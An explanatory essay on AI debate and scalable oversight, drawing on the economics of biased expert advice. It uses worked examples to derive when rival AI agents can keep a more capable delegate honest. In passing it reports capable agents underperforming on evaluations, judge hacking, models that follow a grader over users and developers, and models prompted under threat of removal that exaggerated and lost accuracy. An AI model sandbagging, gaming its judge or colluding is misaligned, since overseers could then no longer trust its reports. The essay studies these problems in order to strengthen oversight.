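# What rival AI agents need in order to keep a more capable AI honest: conditions from the economics of expert advice

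## Biased experts, AI debate and the conditions to be tested

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check directly. Some proposals rely on rivalry between AI agents. One agent does the work or gives an answer, another earns a reward for exposing its errors or defending a different answer, and a human or a weaker AI decides between them. The best known is AI debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a similar problem, in which a decision maker depends on experts who know more and have interests of their own. Some of their theorems show that a decision maker can learn the truth from several biased experts, even if each would mislead when asked alone. Whether an overseer can learn the truth from rival AI agents in the same way depends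 on how many of the theorems' assumptions hold for AI systems.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to rewrite its payment software. The company is the principal. It must decide whether to use the new code, and it knows less about the code than the agent does. The agent is the delegate. A rival is a second AI agent that is rewarded for finding faults in the code. The judge is the person or weaker AI that hears both agents and gives the verdict, either as the principal or on the principal's behalf.

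### One expert with a bias

The economists' basic model has only a sender and a receiver, here the expert and the principal. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the example of spending on a public project. The right amount to spend is the state, which the expert knows and the principal does not. The expert sends a message, and the principal then chooses an action, in this case a budget. Both want a bigger budget when the project warrants it, but the expert always wants a budget somewhat larger than the principal's ideal. That gap is the expert's bias.

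In an equilibrium of this game, the expert's strategy for choosing messages is its best response to how the principal acts on them, and the principal's actions are its best response to what each message reveals about the state under that strategy. In an equilibrium with full revelation, the principal acts as if it knew the state. In a babbling equilibrium, the message is unrelated to the state and the principal ignores it. When messages don't directly affect either party's payoff, babbling is always an equilibrium, even between parties who want exactly the same thing. If the principal ignores every message, the expert has no reason to make its messages informative, and if they are uninformative, the principal is right to ignore them. So proving that a revealing equilibrium exists does not show that the parties will reach it.

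*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of how much a single biased expert can convey. Suppose, for example, that the state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between its action and the state. The expert would prefer an action equal to the state plus 1/12, and its loss is the square of the distance between the principal's action and that preferred action. The expert's bias is therefore 1/12.

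Honest reporting cannot last here. If the principal believed every report, an expert that saw a state of 0.50 would report about 0.58 and get exactly the action it wanted. A principal who understood this would subtract 1/12 from each report. The expert would then add more, and the principal could no longer learn anything from the exact number.

The expert can still report honestly if its message is vaguer, for example if it says only whether the state is "low" (below a cutoff c) or "high" (above it). After "low", the principal knows that the state lies between 0 and c and picks the midpoint, c/2. After "high", it picks (1 + c)/2. For the expert to use the words honestly, it must be indifferent between these two actions when the state is exactly c. Its ideal action at that point, c + 1/12, must therefore lie halfway between them, so c + 1/12 = (1 + 2c)/4 and c = 1/3. The principal then chooses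 1/6 after "low" and 2/3 after "high", which are both 1/4 away from 5/12, the ideal action of an expert at the cutoff.

The principal's average loss is the uncertainty that remains after the message. With no advice, it would choose 1/2 and lose 1/12 on average (this equals the bias only by coincidence). With advice, it can narrow the state to an interval of length 1/3 one third of the time and to an interval of length 2/3 otherwise. The average squared error within an interval is its length squared divided by 12, so the average loss is 1/324 + 8/324 = 1/36. One biased expert therefore removes two thirds of the loss, although the principal learns only which side of 1/3 the state is on.

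A third message would not help. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture, that each interval in this case must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 1/12, each interval must be 1/3 longer than the last, so three intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if the lowest has zero length. At a bias of 1/4 or more, even two intervals do not fit, and the only equilibrium is babbling. Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibrium messages take this interval form under much more general preferences. They also showed, under further conditions, that the principal does better as the expert's preferences come closer to its own, provided the two settle on the most informative equilibrium.

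The continuous scale matters to this result. If the state can take only a few separate values, an expert with a small bias may report it exactly, because even the smallest lie would move the action too far. In Wolitzky's example, the state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. An expert with a bias of 3/16 who sees 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the action is then 1/16 away from the expert's ideal instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would leave the action further from the expert's ideal than the truth would, so full revelation is possible with a single expert.

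### Talk, evidence and commitment

These results are about cheap talk, which means messages that are free to send, that nobody can check and that the expert can send whether or not they are true. Verifiable evidence is a message that an expert can send only if it is true, or that the judge can detect is false. In the software example, the delegate's assurance that it has tested every payment route is cheap talk. A test that the judge can run and a quoted line of code that the judge can look up are both verifiable evidence.

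Evidence can often prove a minimum level of ability but not a maximum. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove by playing that she is at least that good, but she cannot prove that she is no better, because a listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds the same asymmetry into a model of AI agents, in which a capable agent can underperform on an evaluation but a weak one cannot pass tests beyond its ability.

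With good enough evidence, the principal may not need a rival expert. Suppose an expert always wants a higher action and can prove what the state is. If the state is the highest possible, the expert proves it. The principal then takes silence to mean a lower state, so an expert who sees the next highest state gains by proving that one. The same reasoning applies to each state below it, so the principal always learns the state. With cheap talk, where claims can't be proved, the same expert would always claim the highest state and the principal would learn nothing. This argument depends on both sides agreeing which states are good news for the expert, and Sobel notes that full revelation can fail when they don't share such a ranking.

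The result also changes if the principal can commit, which means binding itself in advance to a rule that it might later want to break. The basic cheap-talk model assumes that it can't. In the numerical case above, the principal listens to the expert and then does whatever looks best. If it could instead hand the decision to the expert and stand by the outcome, the expert would always choose the state plus 1/12. The principal would then lose (1/12)², or 1/144, a quarter of what it loses by listening and deciding for itself. Without commitment, the principal can subtract 1/12 from the expert's choice to work out the true state, then overrule the choice. An expert who expects this will choose less candidly.

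### Debate and consultancy

In the basic debate game of Irving and colleagues, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is constant-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument and never sees the full case for and against every destination, which might be too long to read. The verdicts serve as rewards in training, and a trained agent can then answer questions without a debate. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder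 to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues regard whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question.

Consultancy is the single-adviser baseline for debate. One AI agent argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before deciding. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had the consultant defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. They meant this to imitate a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards a model according to people's ratings of its answers. In the bad case, the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Such a consultant's goal is for its assigned answer to win, whether or not it is right, and in theory cheap talk from an adviser with that goal carries no information in any equilibrium. The judge can learn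 something only if there are things the consultant cannot fake or questions it answers badly. Consultancy is therefore a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared debate with a judge who answers alone, and with "open" consultancy, in which the AI agent picks its own side.

### From a theorem to something measurable

It is less clear what it means for an AI agent to have a bias than for an economist or a lobbyist. Bergemann and colleagues apply the same model with squared losses to AI agents and offer two readings of "preferences". On the literal reading, an agent's preferences are the rewards it received in training, though training is so complicated that the resulting preferences may be hard to identify. On the other reading, "preferences" is shorthand for a stable pattern of choices, whatever produces it. They compare the designer of an AI system to an auctioneer,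 who can raise money without knowing how bidders' brains produce their bids. Their designer knows less than the principal in the classical model, since the designer does not need to know the size or direction of the agent's bias. Their agent also takes actions as well as giving advice. They call the setting oversimplified, which seems right, because errors in a payment system do not lie along a line between 0 and 1. The model is still useful for showing which assumptions the result depends on.

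Translating a theorem into a requirement on an AI system takes three steps: pick out an assumption that the proof uses, identify the part of the system that would have to make it true, and find a quantity that measures how close it is to being true. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) contains a convenient theorem for illustrating these steps. A politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity, and asks two economists with opposite leanings for four historical examples each. One side has 32 genuine examples and the other has 8, but the politician does not know which is which. Both economists can easily produce four, so counting the examples they present does not show which side has more.

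Under one of Heckett and Conitzer's rules, the politician announces a random ranking of every set of examples the economists might submit, then sides with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The ranking has nothing to do with wages. The rule works because the economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four and the one with 8 can form only 70, so the economist with 8 holds the top-ranked set about one time in 500.

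This depends on the politician catching any false example. If the economists could invent history, both could submit the set at the top of the ranking, and the politician would learn nothing from the contest. In an AI debate, whatever checks the agents' claims plays the politician's role here. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used a tool that confirms whether a passage quoted by a debater appears in the source text. Tests should measure how often the judge accepts a false quotation, test result or calculation. They should also examine the theorem's other assumptions, which are that each economist cares only about winning, that the politician sticks to the announced ranking, and that the side that deserves to win has many more examples available. The last assumption is far from certain when one striking falsehood is easier to support than a dull truth.

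Six conditions can matter when rival AI agents oversee a delegate. The agents need opposed incentives, so that the rival gains when the delegate's error is exposed. The rival must know enough to find the error and have evidence the judge can check, or the judge will have only two confident assertions to compare. The argument must be structured so that the rival can expose the error, which may mean breaking a large claim into smaller ones until the agents disagree about something the judge can assess. The principal must be able to commit to the announced rule, because the agents respond to the verdicts and rewards they actually expect. The judge must be competent enough that an agent does better by being right than by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is known as judge hacking. Few theorems need all six conditions. Strong evidence can make a rival unnecessary, as when an expert can prove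 the state, and some results about several experts use no evidence.

When an assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that oversight works, but it may still work. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only once training against the judge has converged, and their own experiments used models with no such training. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also used models without this training in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate still raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates,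 while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

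## Why opposed advisers reveal more, and when they reveal nothing

In the public project example, an expert who wanted a slightly bigger budget than the principal could reveal only whether the state was below or above 1/3. The principal could also consult an expert who wants a slightly smaller budget. The first expert, the spender, has a bias of +1/12, and the second, the saver, has a bias of −1/12. Both know the state exactly, and their messages are still cheap talk. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied experts who speak in turn and in public, so the second hears the first before speaking. They proved that the principal always gains from consulting both experts when their biases are opposed, and never does when their biases are in the same direction.

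### Two experts on one scale

In one equilibrium, the spender says whether the state is below or above 2/9, and the saver says whether it is below or above 7/9. Their answers place the state in one of three intervals, and the principal chooses that interval's midpoint, which is 1/9, 1/2 or 8/9. Both experts are honest for the same reason a single expert was. When the state is exactly 2/9, the spender's ideal action is 2/9 + 1/12 = 11/36, which is halfway between 1/9 and 1/2. When the state is exactly 7/9, the saver's ideal action is 7/9 − 1/12 = 25/36, which is halfway between 1/2 and 8/9. If the experts contradict each other, with the spender saying "below 2/9" and the saver saying "above 7/9", the principal can choose 1/2, and then neither expert gains by causing the contradiction.

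The intervals have lengths 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, so the principal's average loss is (8 + 125 + 8)/8,748, or about 0.016. With the spender alone it was 1/36, or about 0.028. The improvement comes from the two ends of the scale, where one adviser's report goes against its own interest. The principal can believe the spender when it says the state is very low, and the saver when it says the state is very high.

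The principal can learn much more by asking whether an objection is self-serving. Suppose the spender speaks first and recommends an action y, which amounts to claiming that the state is y. The saver can then agree or propose something lower. If the spender's claim is true, the saver's ideal action is y − 1/12, so the saver would prefer anything between y − 1/6 and y to y itself. The principal ignores a proposal in that range as self-serving, because the saver would make it even if the spender were honest. But the saver would gain nothing from a proposal of y − 1/6 or lower if the spender were honest, so the principal takes such a proposal as a sign that the spender exaggerated, and accepts it.

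Suppose the state is 0.50, so the saver's ideal is about 0.417. If the spender honestly recommends 0.50, the saver can accept that or propose 0.333 or less. Both 0.50 and 0.333 are 0.083 from the saver's ideal, so the saver has no reason to object. If the spender recommends 0.55 instead, the saver can propose 0.383, which is only 0.033 from its ideal, while 0.55 is 0.133 away. The saver therefore objects, and the spender gets 0.383 instead of the 0.50 it would have got by being honest.

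This check fails when the spender recommends less than 1/6, because an objection 1/6 lower would fall below zero, where no state exists. For states below 1/6, the spender can therefore say only that the state is in that range, and the principal chooses 1/12. The principal learns every state above 1/6 exactly, and its average loss falls to (1/6)³/12, or about 0.0004. Krishna and Morgan proved that no equilibrium is fully revealing when each expert speaks once and in turn, so some loss of this kind is unavoidable in that game.

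The room needed is twice the saver's bias, so the method weakens as the saver becomes more extreme. With biases of +0.3 and −0.3, neither expert would reveal anything alone, since a single expert's advice is worthless once its bias reaches 1/4, but together they can still reveal every state above 0.6. At a bias of 1/2, an objection would have to move the action across the whole scale to pass the test, so no useful objection is left. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in an earlier version of *A Model of Expertise*, call such experts extremists. Two extremists reveal nothing, separately or together, and a second expert adds nothing if the last one to speak is an extremist.

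Two spenders also fail to check each other, because if one exaggerates slightly, the other likes the result and has no reason to object. The principal can do no better than listen to the less biased expert and ignore the other, so adding a reviewer biased in the same direction as the delegate doesn't replace a rival. Using both experts' advice can make things worse. In an example from the 1999 version, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9, and the experts' advice divides the scale at 1/180, 22/180 and 61/180. About two thirds of states fall in the top interval, and the average loss is about 0.025. The less biased expert alone could divide the scale into intervals of length 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for an average loss of about 0.008.

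### A round of rebuttal

Krishna and Morgan found that a chance to rebut can restore full revelation between opposed experts when the sizes of their biases add up to at most 1/2. Biases of +1/12 and −1/12 meet this condition because their sizes add up to 1/6. One way to use the extra round in this case is to divide the scale in half.

If the state is above 1/2, the spender recommends an action and the saver can object, as before. The saver always has room to object because the recommendation is far from the bottom of the scale. If the state is below 1/2, the spender passes. The saver then recommends an action, and the spender uses its second turn to propose a higher one if the saver has understated the state. The principal accepts the spender's proposal only if it is at least 1/6 above the saver's recommendation, since the spender would gain nothing from proposing an action that high if the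 saver had been honest.

The spender gains nothing by choosing the wrong branch. If it recommends a high action when the state is low, the saver can counter the recommendation. If it passes when the state is high, the saver can report the state, and the spender gets no more than it would have by being honest.

The limit of 1/2 follows from which recommendations each adviser can check. The saver can check any recommendation at least twice the saver's bias above the bottom of the scale, and the spender can check any recommendation at least twice the spender's bias below the top. These two regions cover every state as long as twice the sum of the biases is no more than the length of the scale, so the biases can sum to at most half that length.

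### Asking the experts separately

If the experts report without hearing each other's reports, even two spenders can reveal everything. The principal acts on the lower report, so neither spender can raise the budget by exaggerating while the other reports honestly. Battaglini (1999) pointed out, in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, that this fails if the experts can talk beforehand, since both gain by agreeing to exaggerate.

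Battaglini proved that when a spender and a saver report separately, full revelation is possible if and only if their biases sum to no more than half the length of the scale. This is the same limit as with rebuttal, but here full revelation depends on how the principal reacts to disagreement. Suppose the saver reports 0.50 and the spender reports 0.55. Either the state is 0.50 and the spender exaggerated, or it is 0.55 and the saver understated it. A spender who saw 0.50 would gain from any action between 0.50 and 0.667. A saver who saw 0.55 would gain from any action between 0.383 and 0.55. To deter both lies, the principal must respond to this small disagreement with an action below 0.383 or above 0.667, far from both reports.

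A principal that cannot commit in advance has little reason to carry out this punishment. If experts sometimes misread the state, the obvious explanation for a disagreement is that one of them made a mistake, and the sensible action lies between the two reports. Each expert knows this and so has a reason to bias its report. Battaglini showed that when the state lies on a single scale, even a tiny chance of such mistakes rules out truthful full revelation.

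Later results on noisy experts are mixed. Ambrus and Lu, in a paper first circulated as *Robust Almost Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multi-Sender Cheap Talk*, found equilibria that come close to full revelation when the range of states is large enough and the experts' errors are small. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, applied a stricter test by requiring an equilibrium to survive a broad class of beliefs about the noise. The equilibria that pass reveal only which interval the state is in, as in the example with cutoffs at 2/9 and 7/9, even when the range of states is larger. Lu still found it best to consult experts with small and opposite biases. For a decision on a single scale, then, the drop in loss from 0.028 to 0.016 is probably a better guide to what opposition can achieve than the near-perfect results.

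### Decisions with several parts

Many decisions have several parts, and a biased expert may agree with the principal about some of those parts. Battaglini's draft gives the example of the US House of Representatives' 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter rules talked about health and the environment and almost ignored the economic costs, while opponents talked almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. Both sides were biased, but the House still learned a good deal from the two together.

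The published version, Battaglini (2002), proved that two experts can almost always reveal everything about a decision with more than one dimension, however large their biases are. In the simplest case, a principal must set spending on roads and on schools. The first expert wants too much spending on schools but agrees with the principal about roads. The second wants too much spending on roads but agrees with the principal about schools. The principal asks the first expert only about roads and the second only about schools. Neither expert can influence the item it would like to mislead the principal about, so neither gains by lying.

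The same idea works when each expert is biased on both items. If the possible decisions are points on a plane, an expert's bias is the arrow from the principal's ideal point to the expert's. The principal lets the expert's report move the decision only along the line through the principal's ideal point at right angles to this arrow. If the arrow has length b and the decision ends up a distance t along the line from the principal's ideal point, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between the decision and the expert's ideal point is b² + t². The expert can't change b, so even an expert with a large bias does best by making t zero, which is what the principal wants.

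To determine the whole decision, the principal needs two such lines that point in different directions. Battaglini's method therefore fails when the experts' arrows lie along the same line, whether they point the same way or in opposite directions. This makes it a poor fit for AI debate, which is designed to make the agents' interests exactly opposed. The method works when the conflict is partial, because each expert then has something it can be honest about.

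Battaglini's equilibrium is more robust than the ones on a single scale. Any pair of reports corresponds to some possible state, so the principal never has to punish a contradiction, and small mistakes by the experts do no damage. With squared losses, the experts cannot both gain by colluding. They don't need to know each other's ideal points, but the principal must know the direction of each expert's bias. In the payment software example, one agent might care too much about speed and another too much about security. The principal could rely on the speed-minded agent to say how much security the system needs, and on the security-minded agent to say how fast it must be. But if the principal is wrong about what either agent wants, it may trust that agent on a question the agent has reason to answer falsely.

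The result also depends on an unlimited range of decisions. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives the example of a government that divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Under Battaglini's method, the government would let the right-wing analyst's report settle education and the left-wing analyst's report settle the military, with the rest going to healthcare. But either analyst can send a report that pushes the total for education and the military above the budget. No honest pair of reports could do that, so the government has to decide how to respond, and an analyst may gain from that response.

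Ambrus and Takahashi found that the size of the biases matters again once the range of possible states is limited. If the states fill a disc of radius 1, full revelation is possible only when the biases point in the same direction or neither is longer than 1. They then required that the principal's action barely change when the experts' observations are slightly off. On a disc, or any other bounded flat region with a smooth edge, this rules out full revelation, however small the biases, unless they point in exactly the same direction. Under mild conditions, the experts can still convey at least a certain amount of information however biased they become, as long as their biases are not exactly opposite.

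### Tests with human subjects

*Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested Battaglini's construction on 249 students at New York University. In each round, two senders saw a randomly chosen point on each of two circles, and each sent a recommendation to a receiver, who then picked a point on each circle. Each circle had 360 positions, so there were 129,600 possible answers. The receiver earned the most by choosing the true points, while the senders earned the most if the receiver chose points shifted from the true ones in directions that everyone knew. Students played five rounds in each role, then five more as receivers using advice recorded from other groups.

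In the easiest version, each sender agreed with the receiver about one circle and had a bias of 60 degrees on the other. The receiver only had to follow each sender on the circle where that sender had no bias. Vespa and Wilson scored the results from 0% for advice that conveys nothing to 100% for full revelation. The average score in the last five rounds was 77%, and receivers found the exact answer in 58 of 240 cases.

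Vespa and Wilson then rotated the biases so that each sender had a bias on both circles. The score fell to 56% with a partial rotation and 39% with a full one, although in theory rotation makes no important difference. In those two versions, receivers found the exact answer in only one of 665 cases.

In the fully rotated version, one sender wanted the receiver to be 45 degrees too low on the first circle and 45 too high on the second. The other wanted the receiver to be 45 degrees too high on both. Suppose the true points are 100 and 100. The first sender exaggerates by 45 degrees each way and recommends 55 and 145. The second exaggerates by 20 and recommends 120 and 120. On the first circle, the average recommendation is 87.5, which is too low. Both senders push upwards on the second circle, so the 25-degree gap there shows that the first sender exaggerated more. Adding half of that gap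 to 87.5 gives 100. On the second circle, the average is 132.5, and subtracting half of the 65-degree gap on the first circle gives 100.

Receivers did not make this connection. They accounted for the senders' biases on each circle, often sensibly, but treated the circles as two unrelated problems. Senders mostly exaggerated in the direction of their own bias, as the theory predicts. Their departures from the theory explained at most half of the lost information, and most of the loss came from receivers who failed to use the information they had. An AI judge might handle this arithmetic easily, but the experiment shows that the person listening can miss the answer even when advisers behave almost as predicted.

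Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, used a much simpler task with 492 students at National Taiwan University. The state had two parts, left or right and up or down, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the last 30 of 50 rounds, receivers found the right answer 39% of the time with one sender and 48% with two. Under payoffs where each sender's favourite action always matched the receiver's on one of the two parts, they found it 45% of the time with one sender and 73% with two.

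The biggest gain came from limiting what the senders could say. When one sender could say only "left" or "right" and the other only "up" or "down", success rose from 48% to 84%. Senders could no longer contradict each other, and receivers almost always followed them. Lai and colleagues then removed one of the four states, which again let the senders send a pair of messages that matched no possible state. The share of cases in which honest messages were followed by the right action fell from 84% to 50%. The equilibrium depends on the receiver punishing an impossible pair with a particular action, and receivers usually did not take it. This supports the theorists' doubts about equilibria that rely on implausible punishments.

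### When each side wants only to win

Debate differs from all of these cases in what the agents want. The saver wants a smaller budget, but not one that is far too small. If the spender is honest, the saver has no reason to demand a drastic cut, so the principal can learn something from a drastic objection. A debater rewarded only by the verdict wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. If two such debaters can also make any claim without penalty, and the principal can't check what they say, the principal learns nothing from their opposition.

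Suppose a delegate and a rival both know whether the delegate is right, and each cares only about winning. They can speak for any number of rounds, and the judge can follow any rule that depends only on what they say. Let W(a, b) be the delegate's chance of winning when it uses speaking strategy a and the rival uses strategy b. Both agents can say the same things whether the delegate is right or wrong, so W is the same function in both cases.

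Let a and b be the equilibrium strategies when the delegate is right, and a′ and b′ the equilibrium strategies when it is wrong. Then

W(a, b) ≥ W(a′, b) ≥ W(a′, b′).

The first inequality holds because a is the delegate's best reply to b. The second holds because b′ is the rival's best reply to a′, so it makes the delegate's chance of winning as low as possible. The same argument with the two situations swapped gives W(a′, b′) ≥ W(a, b). The two chances are therefore equal, so the delegate wins as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

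Suppose the judge is suspicious of software, and the rival wins 70% of the time whether or not the program has a serious flaw. If half of all programs have one, the judge rightly sides with the rival in 35% of cases and with the delegate in another 15%. The verdict is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A different rule can change how often the rival wins, but it can't make the rival win more often when there is a flaw than when there isn't. More rounds of cheap talk don't help, because the proof covers any number of them. An agent may still happen to tell the truth, but the reward gives it no reason to.

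So opposed incentives alone cannot make debate work. Winning must also be easier for the side that is right. Evidence that the judge can check would make it easier, because a rival can point to a bug only if it exists. The judge's own knowledge would also help, if false claims sound less plausible to someone who knows a little about the subject. In either case, W is no longer the same in every state, and the proof does not apply.

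Another possibility is that liars face a penalty. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two senders who disagree about which of two options a decision maker should choose. Both know the state and can misreport it, but the penalty grows with the size of the lie. Babbling is no longer an equilibrium, although some lying occurs in every equilibrium. Equilibria with full revelation exist, but they again depend on implausible reactions to small changes in what the senders report. In the more plausible equilibria, the decision maker learns the truth only some of the time. The decision maker does best when one option is much better than the other, and in sufficiently extreme cases both senders always tell the truth.

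A second adviser may not be worth having even when lying is costly. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, ran an experiment with senders who had conflicting interests and paid a cost for misreporting. Some decision makers heard from one sender and others from two. In a 2022 version of the paper, they found that the second sender did not increase the information decision makers received. The senders also did worse when they competed, because they spent more on lying than they gained from persuading anyone.

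This gives a direct test for AI debate. Researchers can assign a debater the right answer in some debates and the wrong answer in others, and compare how often it wins with each. They should do this after training both agents to win, since the proof applies to agents that have already found their best replies to each other. If the gap in win rates disappears as the agents get better at winning, the judge's verdict no longer carries information about which answer is right, however strongly the two sides disagree.

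## Whether AI rivals have opposed incentives

A rival is useless as a check if it has no reason to expose the delegate's errors, though opposed incentives alone cannot make a debate informative. Developers can easily give two agents opposed rewards by making their debates constant-sum, as Google DeepMind has done in training debaters. It is harder to know whether the trained agents have opposed aims and whether they will act against each other once people rely on them.

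A rival AI that earned its training rewards by finding bugs in payment software might come to aim at finding bugs, at writing bug reports that the judge accepts, or at pleasing whoever is scoring it. Any of these aims would earn high rewards in training, but they could lead to different behavior later, when nobody is scoring the rival or when a false report is easier to write than a true one. Even agents with opposed aims may fail to act on them, because they make the same mistakes or because each does better by not challenging the other.

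### Paying each agent for one cause

Opposed rewards can be useful even when the advisers start out with no bias. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a decision maker might pay one agent to make the case for a policy and another to make the case against it, instead of asking one agent for both. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model. The decision maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. There may be a good reason for A and, independently, a good reason for B. If there are good reasons for both or for neither, the status quo is best. The decision maker cannot verify the effort agents put into looking for these reasons, or write a contract about the evidence, so it has to base pay on the decision.

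Suppose each search costs the agent 1 and has a 30% chance of finding something. A single agent gets a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the status quo. One search moves the decision 30% of the time. Two searches move it only 42% of the time, because evidence for A and evidence for B cancel out when the agent finds both. The second search adds 12 percentage points, so the agent will do it only if the bonus is at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3. The agent then earns 3.5 on average for work that costs it 2. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no payment based on the decision will get the agent to do both.

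Hiring two advocates costs less. The decision maker pays one only if the decision is A and the other only if it is B. An advocate that searches is paid when it finds something and the other does not, which happens 21% of the time, and an advocate that does not search is never paid. A payment of 1/0.21, or about 4.8, is therefore enough, because it gives each advocate 1 on average, which just covers its effort. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, found that agents who already favour a side cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates.

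The argument applies to debate when the developer cannot score the evidence itself and can reward agents only for the verdict. A rival rewarded for a verdict against the payment software has a reason to keep looking for flaws and gains nothing by finding a strength. But agents in the model cannot forge or conceal evidence, so the model explains why opposed agents search harder but does not address whether they are honest. It also assumes that the agents want the reward.

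Beniers and colleagues found that if the search takes time and the advocate for A finds evidence early, the advocate for B can at best restore the status quo, so it stops searching unless that outcome is also rewarded. They suggest that the advocates search one after the other, so that the second one's pay can depend on what the first has found. In the software case, a rival facing a strong case for approval should still be rewarded for getting the approval narrowed.

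### From reward to aim

People already want money when they are hired, but an AI agent has to acquire an interest in its reward during training, and it may acquire some other interest instead. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far training makes models care about their grader's preferences. They trained copies of a model on invented documents that described a grader with one preference and users or developers with another, and compared how the copies behaved on a task. The more closely a model's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference, the more they counted it as seeking reward.

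They applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The snapshots often followed the grader over users or developers, and later ones did so more. This supports the idea that rewarding agents for winning debates would produce agents that want to win. But an agent that has learned to please a grader has a reason to attack the delegate only while it thinks it is being graded. The run did not involve debates, so it doesn't show whether rivals trained on opposed rewards would keep attacking after training ends.

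A prompt can make models oppose each other fiercely without any training. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, told four leading models that their discussion was a zero-sum game and that the losers would be removed from the platform. The models exaggerated their own contributions and attacked each other more than in an ordinary discussion. When they wrote persuasive essays, their factual accuracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.26 out of 1. On hard search questions, the share of correct answers fell from 24% to 20%. Comments from a neutral judge after each round made the models less hostile and their essays more factual, but accuracy on the search questions dropped to 10%. The models were competing to have their own proposals adopted, so none had the job of refuting a false one.

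Debate usually assigns sides, so an agent may have to argue against what it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral and other subjective questions, repeatedly and in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated each model's usual answer as its belief. The models then debated these questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

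All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it preferred those that went against the model's belief, rating them as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the other side. Assigning a model a side it disbelieves therefore seems to produce real opposition, though that debater wins less often. This handicap helps when two debaters share a true belief, because it weakens the one defending the false answer, but when their shared belief is false, it weakens the one defending the truth.

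Part of the handicap may come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was debating. If it tends to share the debaters' opinions, a debater that defends its own belief is also arguing for the side the judge already favors.

Rival agents are less certain to oppose each other if they choose their own sides. When Carro and colleagues told a model about a judge who would probably disagree with its belief, the model often chose to argue for the judge's view. Two rivals that choose this way could both argue for the judge's view.

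### Errors that rivals share

A rival that wants to win may still miss an error because it would have made the same one. It will then approve the delegate's work if the rules allow it, or have to guess at what is wrong if the rules require it to object.

Models share errors much more often than chance predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. On one set of test results, the two gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. On another, the figure was 60%. The overlap was greater for related models and for more accurate ones, so better rivals may make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

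This makes a panel of AI judges less useful than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which is encouraging for debate because a lone dissenter who is outvoted could still persuade the judge if it can show why it is right.

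Taking the rival from a different model family seems an obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on two things. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Then 13% of false claims are accepted by both models. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to 11%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 20% lowers it to 10%.

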